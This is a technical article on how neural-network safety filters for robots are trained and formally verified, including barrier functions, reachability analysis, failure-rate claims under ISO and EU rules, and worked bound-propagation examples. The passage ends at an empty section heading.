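# Verifying Learned Safety Filters for Robots, and What It Takes to Trust Their Inference at Runtime

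## What a learned safety filter does, and why training does not certify it

A safety filter is the part of a robot's control software that monitors the actions the robot is about to take and overrides those that would lead to a failure, such as a collision or a fall. It sits between the motors and the task policy, the controller that pursues the robot's job. *The Safety Filter*, a survey by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), gives examples that include a quadrotor drone hovering in wind and a four-legged robot staying on its feet when a person kicks it. Many recent filters are neural networks, which engineers train because the exact calculation is infeasible for a robot whose motion takes more than a handful of numbers to describe. Training does not guarantee that the network is right, so researchers also work on verification, which means proving that a given filter does what its designers claim or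 establishing an upper limit on how often it fails.

The filter separates safety from performance. Hsu and colleagues show that with a perfect filter, the task policy can ignore safety and still do its job as well as any safe controller could. This is useful when the task policy is a large trained network that nobody can analyse, but it also means the whole safety argument rests on the filter.

### Monitor, fallback and intervention

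Suppose a delivery robot is rolling down a corridor towards a person who is standing still. Let s be its speed of approach and d the gap between them in metres, not counting the clearance the designer requires. The brakes can slow the robot by at most 2 m/s². Several times a second, the task policy proposes an acceleration, and the filter either passes it on or changes it.

To decide, the filter needs a fallback policy, a controller whose only purpose is to avoid the failure. Here the fallback is full braking, which stops a robot moving at s m/s within s²/4 metres, or 2.25 m at 3 m/s. A component called the monitor checks whether the fallback could still prevent a collision after the proposed action. Some monitors simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the next state. Others evaluate a function, computed in advance, that gives the answer for every state. In a learned filter, the network is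 usually trained to represent this function.

The simplest way for the filter to intervene is to switch policies. The task policy's action goes through if the next state passes the check, and otherwise the fallback policy takes over. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, used a switch of this kind on a small racing car, with a standard linear controller as the fallback. Switching interferes as little as possible, but if the task policy keeps pushing the robot towards the limit, the filter switches on and off repeatedly and the motion becomes jerky. The alternative is to solve a small optimisation problem at each control cycle to find, among the actions that meet a safety condition, the one closest to the task policy's proposal.

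With either scheme, the fallback policy may never run, but the filter keeps it available. If the robot starts in a state from which the fallback works, and the filter blocks every action that would lead to a state from which it does not, the fallback will work from every later state too. Hsu and colleagues prove this for filters in general, assuming the monitor never passes an unsafe action, but training a monitor does not guarantee that.

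### Safe sets and the two functions that describe them

The failure set is the set of states that the robot must never reach. In the corridor, it is every state with d below zero. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) notes that actions that break no constraint now can still lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a robot moving at 3 m/s with 2 m to go has not touched anyone yet, but it can no longer brake in time.

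So the filter has to work with a smaller set. A set of states is control invariant if some allowed control can always keep the state inside it, and a control invariant set that contains no failures is a safe set. The states in which the robot stands still and touches nothing form a safe set, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may not want a robot that does nothing. A useful filter needs a large safe set, which is hard to find, because a filter with a small one intervenes constantly. Engineers call a filter permissive if it intervenes rarely. The most permissive filter uses the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which the robot can stay safe. For the corridor robot, that is every state with d ≥ s²/4.

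Two kinds of function describe safe sets, and learned filters approximate one or the other.

A control barrier function B takes a state and returns a number that is non-negative on the safe set and negative on the failure set. Write the motion as ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u, where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, u the control, f the drift of the robot when the control is zero, and G the effect of the control. In the form that Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, set out to verify, B must satisfy, at every state where B(x) ≥ 0,

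sup over u of [∇B(x)·f(x) + ∇B(x)·G(x)u] + αB(x) ≥ 0.

The bracket is the rate at which B changes as the robot moves, where ∇B is the gradient, or the slopes of B along each state variable. The supremum is the largest value of this rate over the controls the actuators can deliver, and α is a positive constant. Deep inside the set, where B is large, the condition allows B to fall quickly. At the edge, where B is zero, some control must keep B from falling. If the condition holds everywhere on the set, the set is control invariant.

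For the corridor robot, B = d − s²/4 works. Its rate of change is −s + su/2, where u is the braking, and full braking (u = 2) makes that zero. With α = 1 in the condition and a speed of 3 m/s, a smallest-correction filter lets the robot accelerate by up to 0.5 m/s² when it is 6 m away, but requires braking of at least 1.5 m/s² at 3 m. A switching filter would let the robot continue at 3 m/s until the gap had shrunk to 2.25 m, then brake as hard as the robot can.

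The safety value function V answers a different question: along the best trajectory the robot can achieve from here, how small does the safety margin get? Let g(x) be the margin now, negative in the failure set. Then V satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′) },

where w is the action of an opponent and x′ is the state one step later. The value is the present margin or the best obtainable from the next step on, whichever is lower, so one bad moment anywhere ahead fixes the result. V appears on both sides, which is why control theorists call this a fixed-point equation. Rufus Isaacs developed the underlying theory at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s, for games of pursuit and evasion, and the method of solving such equations for safety goes by the name of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The states with V ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set, and the control that attains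 the maximum is the best possible fallback policy.

The opponent can be wind, an error in the model or a person. If the person in the corridor stands still, V is d − s²/4, the gap left over after the hardest possible stop. If the person might walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, and the robot can reverse at least that fast, the gap it needs becomes (s + 1.5)²/4. At 2 m/s that is a little over 3 m, compared with 1 m when the person stands still. Planning for the worst a person could do requires a much larger gap, which is why some filters estimate what the person intends.

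Hsu and colleagues point out that where V is smooth, it is itself a valid control barrier function for the maximal safe set. In some papers, negative values are safe, but here non-negative always means safe.

### Why engineers train these functions

The classical way to compute V is to lay a grid over the state space, store a value at each point and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle. For a problem with three state variables, Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, used a reference grid with 101 points along each axis, or about a million points in total. The same spacing takes about a trillion points with six variables, which is about four terabytes at four bytes each, and a million times more with nine. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, put the practical limit at five variables, and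 Hsu and colleagues put it at six. Bansal and Tomlin mention attempts at seven on a very coarse grid, where numerical errors accumulate quickly. Modeling a car and a pedestrian can exceed most of these limits. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) uses seven physical variables for the pair, and eighteen variables when the car's estimates about the pedestrian count as part of the state.

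DeepReach, the method of Bansal and Tomlin, uses a neural network instead of a grid. The network takes a state and a time and is trained to return the value. Because the correct values aren't available as training data, the error is computed from the equation itself. At randomly sampled states, the training program inserts the network's output and its gradients into the continuous-time version of the equation, measures the difference between the two sides (the residual), and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The value is known only at the end of the time horizon, where it equals the present margin, so training starts there and works backwards. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) uses a form of DeepReach that builds this final condition into the network's output, so the network has to learn only the rest.

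DeepReach works well enough to be useful. On a three-variable chase between two vehicles, which has a near-exact solution for comparison, it misclassified 0.43% of the state space by volume after about 16 hours of training on one graphics processor. A nine-variable problem with three vehicles took 20 hours and revealed unsafe states that methods needing less computation had missed. Engineers had usually solved such problems for each pair of vehicles and merged the results, but from some states a pursuer can force two evaders to collide even though every pair, taken alone, is safe.

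Reinforcement learning is another way to train a safety filter, and it needs only a simulator, whereas DeepReach needs explicit equations of motion. In the adversarial version, one network learns to keep the robot safe, a second learns the disturbances most likely to defeat it, and a third, the critic, learns the value function from their interaction. *MAGICS* (2024) trains all three on a time-discounted form of Isaacs's equation and proves that training converges locally to an equilibrium, but this does not establish that the resulting controller avoids collisions from any particular state. Simpler variants leave out the adversary, as *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) does in its basic equation. Other methods use supervised learning instead. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) constructs approximate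 teacher actions using the fact that the best emergency action is usually an extreme one, such as full left or full brake. It reports accurate value functions on benchmarks of up to 80 dimensions, so the number of dimensions is no longer the obstacle it was for grids.

Barrier functions are trained more directly. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loss, which penalises the network wherever a sampled state violates one of the defining conditions. A useless function that labels nearly every state unsafe can satisfy this loss, because an empty safe set violates none of the conditions. Designers therefore add a term that rewards the network for marking certain states as safe, but they have to guess which states to include. If they include too many, no valid barrier function fits the guess, and the trained network violates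 the invariance condition somewhere. So, Serlin and colleagues avoid the guess by learning the value function of an existing controller. Their method produces large safe sets, including one for a 16-variable model of an F-16 jet, but they stress that they can't claim any safety guarantee without verification.

### Why a good fit is not a guarantee

Even a 0.43% error can be dangerous in a safety filter, depending on where it occurs. Deep inside the safe set, the robot doesn't need an accurate value, because any positive estimate lets it continue. Near the boundary, a small error can change the sign of V, which determines whether the filter intervenes. If the network overestimates the corridor robot's value by 10 cm, the filter will let the robot keep accelerating through a 10 cm band in which it can no longer stop in time. An efficient task policy also tends to drive the robot towards that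 boundary, because fast, direct routes pass close to obstacles. The error rate in operation can therefore be much higher than the rate over uniformly sampled states.

The problem is worse in high dimensions, where most of a safe set can be close to its edge. Shrinking a ball's radius by 1% removes about 3% of its volume in three dimensions, about 17% in eighteen, and more than half in eighty.

Ordinary training also does not push the error in the harmless direction. *ConDR* (2026) traces the dangerous case to a positive residual, which raises the learned value above the true one, so that unsafe states pass as safe. The learned function is exact only if the residual is zero over the whole domain. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, study networks that take the obstacle layout as an extra input and so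 must cover a whole family of problems. They find that in rare layouts the filter silently marks some unsafe states as safe. Both papers respond by training the network to err low. For a ten-variable quadrotor, Jang and Xiao report markedly lower collision rates than the methods they compare with. This is real progress, but the rates were measured only on the cases tried.

A filter's designers want to make a claim about every state in a region, which contains infinitely many. Sampling doesn't come close to covering them when the state has many dimensions. DeepReach drew 65,000 states at each of 110,000 training steps, about seven billion in all, but a grid of seven billion points over eighteen variables has fewer than four points along each axis. A targeted search for violations does better than random sampling but still leaves states unchecked. It usually starts from a sampled state and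 follows the network's gradient towards a violation, so it explores only nearby states. Clement and colleagues describe how such a search can find no violations while unsafe states remain elsewhere, and how the formal check that follows then finds them and leads to more training.

A verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region, can close that gap in principle, but the proof may take too long to compute. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which have two states: they pass a positive input through unchanged or replace a negative one with zero. Within any fixed pattern of states, the network is a plain linear function, but the number of patterns can double with every unit added. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Listing every violating region is even harder. Clement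 and colleagues note that doing so exactly is #P-hard, a class of counting problems at least as difficult as anything in NP, so they compute an approximate list and use it only to guide training. Verifiers do succeed on networks of useful size, but nobody can guarantee in advance that the proof for a particular filter will finish.

Bounding the network's output is not enough to verify a barrier function either, because the condition contains the network's gradient, ∇B, multiplied by f and G. For most robots, f and G contain many sines, cosines and products of variables, and the gradient is a product with one factor per layer. A tool that bounds the output over a region must be extended before it can bound this combined expression. Vertovec and colleagues call verification the main computational bottleneck of the approach, constrained by the size of the network and the number of state variables.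 They say that before their work, the more efficient verifiers that split the state space into pieces handled only ReLU barrier functions, whose gradients are easy to compute.

That restriction is a problem because verifiers were not first built to handle the smooth networks that fit the safety problem best. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its gradient jumps from one constant to another, and Bansal and Tomlin found that ReLU networks failed to learn the correct value function in their test. Smooth networks built from sine waves learned it with roughly a tenth of the error.

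The last difficulty is physical, because the barrier condition requires a control that is good enough and that the actuators can deliver. A familiar driving rule, keeping a gap of at least one second of travel, can fail this requirement. The rule corresponds to B = d − s, where d is the gap and s is the speed. With unlimited braking, B would be a valid barrier function. With braking limited to 2 m/s², the best achievable rate of change of B is −s + 2. This is negative at any speed above 2 m/s, so a robot at the boundary going faster than that will break the rule however hard it brakes. At 5 m/s, the rule treats a 5 m gap as safe, but the robot needs 6.25 m to stop and would hit the person at about 2.2 m/s.

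For a point mass with limited force and no limit on speed, So and colleagues work through the same family of rules and find that the only valid member forbids any approach. They consider actuator limits the main difficulty in proving that a candidate barrier function is valid, and note that many papers leave these limits out.

One way to get a guarantee is to do the proof before building the network. *ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) starts from a hand-designed family of barrier functions for a simple model of a car near a fixed round obstacle. Its program first proves that every orientation of the car has a safe steering angle within the steering limit, then constructs a small network that returns such an angle. In a driving simulator with pedestrians as obstacles, the filter cut collisions by 99.4% to 100%. But the method is less general than training, which is attractive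 because it needs no formula. Here someone had to find the formula, and it covers only one vehicle model and one kind of obstacle. Of trained filters, Hsu and colleagues write that networks used as monitors "come with no guarantees".

### Two meanings of "inference"

In this literature, "inference" has two unrelated meanings. Roboticists who work with people use it to mean estimating something the robot cannot see. In Hu's example, a car watches a person at the roadside and updates its belief about whether they are on foot or riding a Segway and where they are heading. "Runtime inference" is a clear name for this. Engineers who deploy neural networks use "inference" to mean running a trained network to get its output, as Bansal and Tomlin do when they note that the filter needs the network's gradients "at the inference time". "Network execution" is a less ambiguous term for this second meaning.

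The distinction matters because the two can fail separately. A car may compute every output of its network correctly and still misjudge what a pedestrian intends. Its estimate of the pedestrian may also be perfect while its processor returns a slightly different value from the one the verifier analysed. In the title of Hu's 2026 paper, "trusted inference" refers to the robot's estimate of another agent. The paper concerns the states in which that estimate is likely to be reliable, and a filter that uses such estimates to be less cautious. It is a separate question whether the robot's hardware reproduces the verified network exactly, including the rounding of its arithmetic.

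## Choosing the safety claim and the level of assurance it must reach

Before anyone can verify a safety filter, its designers have to write down the safety claim. "Safe" can mean that the robot never hits anyone, that it hits nobody in the next ten seconds, or that it hits someone in fewer than one run in a thousand. The choice determines which verification methods can work and what a person standing near the robot can rely on.

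### Four claims, from strongest to weakest

The strongest claim is that the safe set is control invariant, meaning that for every state in it and every disturbance up to a stated limit, some allowed control always keeps the robot inside. A bystander is then safe for as long as the robot runs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one verifier, expresses such tasks as proving that F(x) > 0 for all x in a box of states, where F can combine the network with the robot's equations of motion. The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and designers can't claim anything from an "unknown" result.

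Even a complete proof of invariance has limits. It shows that a suitable control exists, so the designers must still show that the filter picks one. It also applies only when the robot starts inside the safe set. If someone steps out of a doorway 1 m ahead of the corridor robot while it is moving at 3 m/s, the robot is immediately outside that set, and the proof no longer applies. Finally, the proof rules out only what the designers put in the failure set. If they included contact with the chassis but forgot the parcel sticking out at the front, the parcel can hit someone without violating the claim.

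A weaker claim is that no trajectory from a given set of starting states fails within a time limit. Li and colleagues describe how to compute a box guaranteed to contain every state the robot can reach in one step, then repeat the calculation from that box. If no box touches the failure set, and the boxes also cover motion between steps, the robot is safe through the last computed step. This claim is about a particular controller, so it covers what the filter actually does, not only what it could do.

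The time limit matters, though. Suppose the corridor robot is moving at 3 m/s toward a person standing still 2 m away. Under full braking, it reaches the person after one second, still moving at 1 m/s. A proof with a limit of 0.9 seconds would classify this state as safe. The limit has to be at least 1.5 seconds, the time the robot needs to stop from 3 m/s. The limit no longer matters if every trajectory ends with the robot at rest, clear of everything and able to stay there.

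A weaker claim still is the statistical one that at most a fraction ε of starts leads to a failure within the time limit, with confidence 1−β. Designers obtain it from rollouts, and β is the probability of drawing a sample that leads them to a false claim. The fraction is an average over starts, so it may not describe a particular bystander's risk. If ε is 0.1%, all the failing starts could involve a person waiting in the same recess beside the lift, and somebody who waits there every morning would run a much higher risk than one in a thousand. The average also depends on how the designers drew the starts.

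Statistical claims also need careful wording. Hu's general objective limits the probability that the robot is in the failure set at each time step. The guarantee Hu then uses, from Lin and Bansal, limits the probability that the robot fails at any point during a run. A limit of 0.1% per step could allow up to 10% of 100-step runs to fail. Hu also mentions a stricter version that counts a run as bad if the robot leaves the safe set at all, even if it hits nothing. Under that version, most runs end in a state the filter still considers safe. But ε does not carry over to a second run, because the end states of the first are not a fresh sample from the original distribution.

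The weakest of the four is the same statistical claim restricted to starts that pass an extra test, such as Hu's test of whether the robot's runtime inference is likely to be reliable. Bystanders get the same assurance as before if their encounter passes, and none otherwise. Suppose the robot fails in 1% of the 80% of encounters that pass, and carries on in the other 20%, where it fails 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 2.8%, nearly three times the certified figure. Designers who make a restricted claim therefore have to say what the robot does when an encounter fails the test, and what they can show about that behavior.

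The claims are ranked by logical strength, so each one implies those below it. If the filter keeps the robot in an invariant set that contains no failures, then no run from that set fails within any time limit, and ε is zero. The reverse implications do not hold. A stronger claim does not always protect more people, however, because a proof for a small set may be less useful in practice than a good statistical result for a large one.

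### Assumptions to write beside the claim

All four claims are about a model of the robot and its surroundings. Rollouts have the same limitation, because they run in a simulator that contains the same model. Any claim should come with at least seven assumptions, and each row of the table shows what happens to the corridor robot when one of them fails and the rest hold. The robot is at the edge of its safe set, moving at 3 m/s, 2.25 m from a person standing still. If every assumption holds, full braking stops it just in time.

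| Assumption | What the claim relies on | What happens instead | Robot's speed at contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Brakes act at once | Brakes take effect after 0.2 s | 1.5 m/s |
| Disturbance bounds | Level floor | Floor slopes down by 5% | 1.5 m/s |
| Actuator limits | Braking of 2 m/s² | Worn brakes deliver half of that | 2.1 m/s |
| Behaviour of other agents | Person stands still | Person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 1.9 m/s |
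| State measurement | Exact gap | Sensor reads 20 cm too much | 0.9 m/s |
| Control rate | Filter checks continuously | Filter checks every 0.1 s | up to 1.1 m/s |
| Arithmetic | Exact numbers | Processor rounds the gap to one of 256 values between 0 and 20 m | up to 0.4 m/s |

In some rows the robot has nearly stopped when it touches the person, but a claim of no contact is false in every row. Designers can allow for each departure in advance. For instance, a filter designed for a 0.2-second delay can start braking 0.6 m earlier.

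Leaving out an assumption is worse than getting its value slightly wrong, because nobody can check a claim with a missing assumption. For example, the claim "this set is control invariant" might come with no limit on disturbances. If it covers every disturbance, it is false, since a hard enough shove defeats any brakes. If it covers only the disturbances the designers simulated, a customer can't tell whether it applies to a building with ramps. Similarly, nobody can check a collision rate without a description of how the simulated pedestrians walked.

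Assumptions about people are especially easy to break. Hu's driving example limits a pedestrian to 2 m/s in either direction along one axis of the road scene, and a Segway rider to 8 m/s in only one direction. Someone running at 3 m/s in the other direction fits neither description. Hu states these limits, so a reader can see that the safety result does not cover that runner.

### Failure rates in the robot standards

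How small should ε be? Machine-safety standards set numerical targets, but they do so per hour of operation. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades safety functions by performance level (PL) from a to e, with each level corresponding to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The current edition of ISO 10218, the two-part standard for industrial robots, uses three of the five levels as follows.

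| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Examples in ISO 10218:2025 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Minimum for Class I robots |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Default for the emergency stop |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Class II robots; default for the protective stop and for reduced speed |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | |

The upper limit for level d is one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation.

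The two robot classes are new. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that a Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kg, a top speed of 250 mm/s and a maximum force of 50 N, which is below the pain threshold of every body part in the study behind the limit. The robot must meet these limits by construction, without help from its safety functions. Every other industrial robot is in Class II. The 2011 edition required level d from all robots, with a two-channel design in which no single fault disables the safety function. The 2025 edition also accepts a simpler design with one regularly tested channel, provided its rate of dangerous failures stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 2.3 million hours.

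Part 2 of the standard covers complete robot installations. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Part 2 gives almost every conceivable safety function a default level, which a designer can change after a more thorough risk assessment. A learned filter that halts a robot arm before it reaches a person works much like a protective stop, so level d would be the natural target.

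These figures do not translate directly into a value for ε, even once the number of runs per hour is known. Engineers calculate a performance level from the circuit's layout, the expected time until its components fail dangerously, and the share of faults that its self-tests catch, so the calculation covers hardware failures. A trained network can give a wrong answer while every component works, and every robot with the same network will give the same wrong answer in the same state. Safety engineers call this a systematic fault. ISO 13849-1 handles such faults in software mainly through rules on how engineers specify, write and test the program, and assigns them no hourly rate. A filter could therefore run on hardware that meets level d and still give a wrong answer in one encounter in a hundred.

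Many bystanders are also outside the scope of the robot standard. Part 1 of ISO 10218, *Robotics* (2025), excludes service robots and consumer products to which the public can have access. ISO 10218 therefore sets a required performance level for a robot arm beside a factory worker, but not for a delivery robot that a visitor meets in a hospital corridor.

### What EU law asks of a learned safety component

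EU law covers the delivery robot. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. It applies to machinery and to safety components, including software. It excludes most road vehicles, so a car like the one in Hu's example falls under other rules.

The Regulation's list of higher-risk products includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* states that a third party must assess everything on that part of the list. The manufacturer cannot simply declare that the product complies, but must have it assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the purpose.

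It is unclear whether this includes a filter whose weights never change after training. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and considers the term much broader than many technologists would assume. On a narrow reading, a frozen network does not evolve, so it might count as an ordinary logic unit for safety functions. The manufacturer could then certify it without a notified body, but only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Following a harmonised standard, which is one the European Commission has officially listed, creates a presumption of compliance with the law. The Commission's guide to the Regulation may settle the question. IBF Solutions reported that the guide was due in the last quarter of 2026 and that only draft chapters, dated 18 October, were available.

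The robot standards do not fill the gap. The Commission listed both parts of ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, but under the outgoing Directive, and it lists standards under the new Regulation separately. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes that there are no harmonised standards for AI in machinery under the Regulation yet. The legal requirements still apply without them.

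Those European Union requirements oblige manufacturers to design control systems so that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". Taken literally, this is close to the invariance claim, and any ε above zero would fall short. But under the same annex, manufacturers must estimate the probability of injury as part of their risk assessment, and if the state of the art does not allow them to meet every objective, they must come as close as they can. A manufacturer can therefore use statistical evidence to support the risk assessment, but the requirements do not set a permitted failure rate for control systems or specify what ε or β would be good enough. In a case that goes to a notified body, the manufacturer has to persuade its assessors that the evidence is sufficient.

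Some requirements for learned systems are more concrete. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Manufacturers must also prevent changes to settings or rules, including changes during a learning phase, that could create a hazard. This last requirement would restrict a filter that kept training after delivery, and any proof about the filter's original weights would no longer apply to it.

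The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, stops most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on those listed under the AI Act.

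This could give statistical evidence a firmer place in the law. The requirements the Commission must carry over include the AI Act's article on risk management, which requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they define in advance. A certified limit on ε fits that description well. However, the article sets no numerical value and requires only that the thresholds suit the system's intended purpose.

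## Proving the barrier condition for every state

To prove that a safe set is control invariant, a designer must show that the barrier condition holds at every state in it. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes of states, and a learned safe set can have any shape, because the network's own output defines it. If the designer asks for the condition over a whole box, the proof will often fail at states outside the safe set, where nobody needs it to hold. So the usual approach is to put the exception into the property. For every x in the box,

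B(x) < 0, or sup over u of [∇B(x)·f(x) + ∇B(x)·G(x)u] + αB(x) ≥ 0.

States outside the safe set meet the condition by satisfying its first half. A separate, easier check shows that B is negative throughout the failure set. Li and colleagues also require the box to contain the entire safe set. Otherwise the robot could leave the box and enter unchecked states.

The bracket is linear in u, so one of the extreme controls always attains the supremum. The verifier therefore needs to compare only the extreme controls, even though the supremum covers infinitely many.

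The proof then runs as a loop:

1. Search for a counterexample. α,β-CROWN starts from a large batch of states and follows the gradient towards a violation. One violating state settles the matter.
2. Bound the left side of the inequality, by computing a number that it cannot fall below anywhere in the box. If that number is zero or more, the box is done.
3. If the bound is negative, split the box in two and repeat on each half.

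The loop ends when every piece has a proof, the search finds a counterexample, or time runs out, in which case the answer is "unknown". The bounding in step 2 is bound propagation, and the splitting is branch and bound.

### An example small enough to do by hand

Take a system with one state variable, ẋ = 0.5x + u, where the control u lies between −1 and 1. Without control, x moves away from zero, and moves faster the further it gets. Failure means |x| > 1. The candidate barrier is B(x) = 1 − |x|, which a network with two ReLUs represents exactly as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Let α = 1.

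This case can be proved with algebra. For positive x, the slope of B is −1 and the best control is u = −1, so the left side of the inequality is −0.5x + 1 + (1 − x), or 2 − 1.5x. By symmetry, it is 2 − 1.5|x| in general. Its minimum over the set is 0.5, at the edges, so the barrier is valid.

A verifier has to reach the same conclusion from bounds. Suppose it is working on the box from −0.25 to 0.75. It bounds three terms separately:

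- The drift term is the slope of B times 0.5x. The slope lies between −1 and 1 and the drift between −0.125 and 0.375, so the product is at least −0.375.
- The control term is the slope times u. The slope could have either sign, so neither direction of push is sure to help. But u = 0 does no harm, so this term is at least 0.
- B itself is at least 0.25.

The total is −0.125, which is inconclusive. The true minimum on this box is 0.875. The bound is too low because it combines a slope of −1 in the drift term with a slope of 0 in the control term, and no state has both.

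Splitting the box at 0 gives each part a single slope. On the left part the slope is 1, and the bound is −0.125 + 1 + 0.75 = 1.625. On the right part the slope is −1, and the bound is −0.375 + 1 + 0.25 = 0.875. Both parts pass. The remaining boxes, from −1 to −0.25 and from 0.75 to 1, each have a bound of 0.5 without splitting, so four boxes are enough to prove the condition for the whole set.

With a weaker actuator, |u| ≤ 0.4, the left side becomes 1.4 − 1.5|x|, which is negative once |x| exceeds about 0.93, and a search would quickly find a violation such as x = 0.95. Raising α narrows the failing band but cannot remove it. At x = 1, B is zero, so α has no effect, and the drift of 0.5 exceeds the maximum push of 0.4.

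Discarding the states that failed does not make the rest safe. At x = 0.9 the inequality holds, but the drift is 0.45, so the state moves outwards whatever the controller does. Every state beyond 0.8 will eventually leave the set. The condition allows B to fall in the interior on the assumption that something will stop it at the edge, so a violation anywhere in the set invalidates the proof for the whole set.

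The same calculation can cover disturbances. If wind adds a term w of at most 0.3 to the motion, it can lower the left side by at most 0.3, which leaves 0.2 at the edge. The original barrier tolerates anything up to 0.5. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) handle disturbances this way for Lyapunov functions, which are related to barrier functions and prove that a system settles near a target. They add a term equal to the size of the function's slope in the disturbed directions multiplied by the disturbance limit. The verifier could instead take w as an extra input, but this adds a dimension to the box and so requires much more computation.

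### How bounds pass through a network

The bound B ≥ 0.25 was easy to see in the example, but for a network with hundreds of units, the verifier has to compute such a bound.

The simplest method computes each unit's range of possible values from the ranges of the units that feed into it. On the box from −0.25 to 0.75, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 0.75 and ReLU(−x) between 0 and 0.25, so B is at least 1 − 0.75 − 0.25 = 0. This bound is valid but too low, because the two ReLUs reach their maxima at different states. Such errors accumulate with each additional layer.

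Linear bound propagation keeps track of these dependencies by using lines in place of ranges. Suppose a ReLU's input y lies between l and u. (This u is an upper limit, not the control.) If l is at least 0, the output is y. If u is at most 0, the output is 0. If the range includes both signs, two lines enclose the graph:

ky ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), for any k between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. In the example, it gives ReLU(x) ≤ 0.75x + 0.1875 and ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.25x + 0.1875. Subtracting both from 1 gives B ≥ 0.625 − 0.5x. The lowest value of that line on the box is 0.25, which is the exact minimum of B there.

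In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units. To get a lower bound, it replaces each unit with a positive weight by its lower line and each unit with a negative weight by its upper line. The result is a linear function of the inputs to that layer, which are weighted sums of the units one layer back, so the verifier repeats the substitution. When only the state variables remain, the minimum over the box is at a corner. Li and colleagues estimate that one such pass takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient calculation. The lines require l and u for every unit, and the tightest way to find them is to run the same procedure from each unit in turn.

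The slope k is free, and a good choice can tighten the final bound considerably. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes how α-CROWN tunes all these slopes by gradient descent. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes, not to the α in the barrier condition. The β refers to a method for splitting on individual units instead of on states. For smooth functions such as tanh or sine, the lines are tangents and chords of the curve.

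### Gradients and products

The verifier must also bound the gradient of B, which is a product of one matrix per layer. Each matrix holds the layer's weights multiplied by the slopes of its activation functions at the current state. Those slopes vary over the box, so the verifier must bound them too. For a ReLU whose input could have either sign, the slope is 0 or 1. For tanh, the verifier encloses the slope between two lines, as it does for tanh itself.

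Next it has to multiply these varying quantities together. If p lies between p₁ and p₂, and q between q₁ and q₂, then (p − p₁)(q − q₁) cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives

pq ≥ p₁q + q₁p − p₁q₁.

The same argument with the upper limits gives pq ≥ p₂q + q₂p − p₂q₂, and two similar linear bounds limit the product from above. Together the four bounds form the McCormick envelope. Because they are linear, the backward pass can continue through them. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. Vertovec and colleagues weight them equally, though they note that the weights could be tuned.

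Vertovec and colleagues apply the envelope first between layers, to bound the gradient, and then again to bound the product of the gradient and the robot's dynamics. The dynamics also need linear bounds, so the method replaces f and G on each region with a first-order Taylor expansion and a guaranteed limit on the remainder. α,β-CROWN instead adds the gradient calculation to the network as extra operations and bounds the combined expression as a single function.

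Splitting works well on smooth networks because the envelope's error is at most a quarter of the width of p times the width of q, so halving both widths cuts this bound by three quarters. In a ReLU network, the slope jumps at a kink, and shrinking the box does not narrow the slope's range as long as the kink runs through the box.

### Deciding where to split

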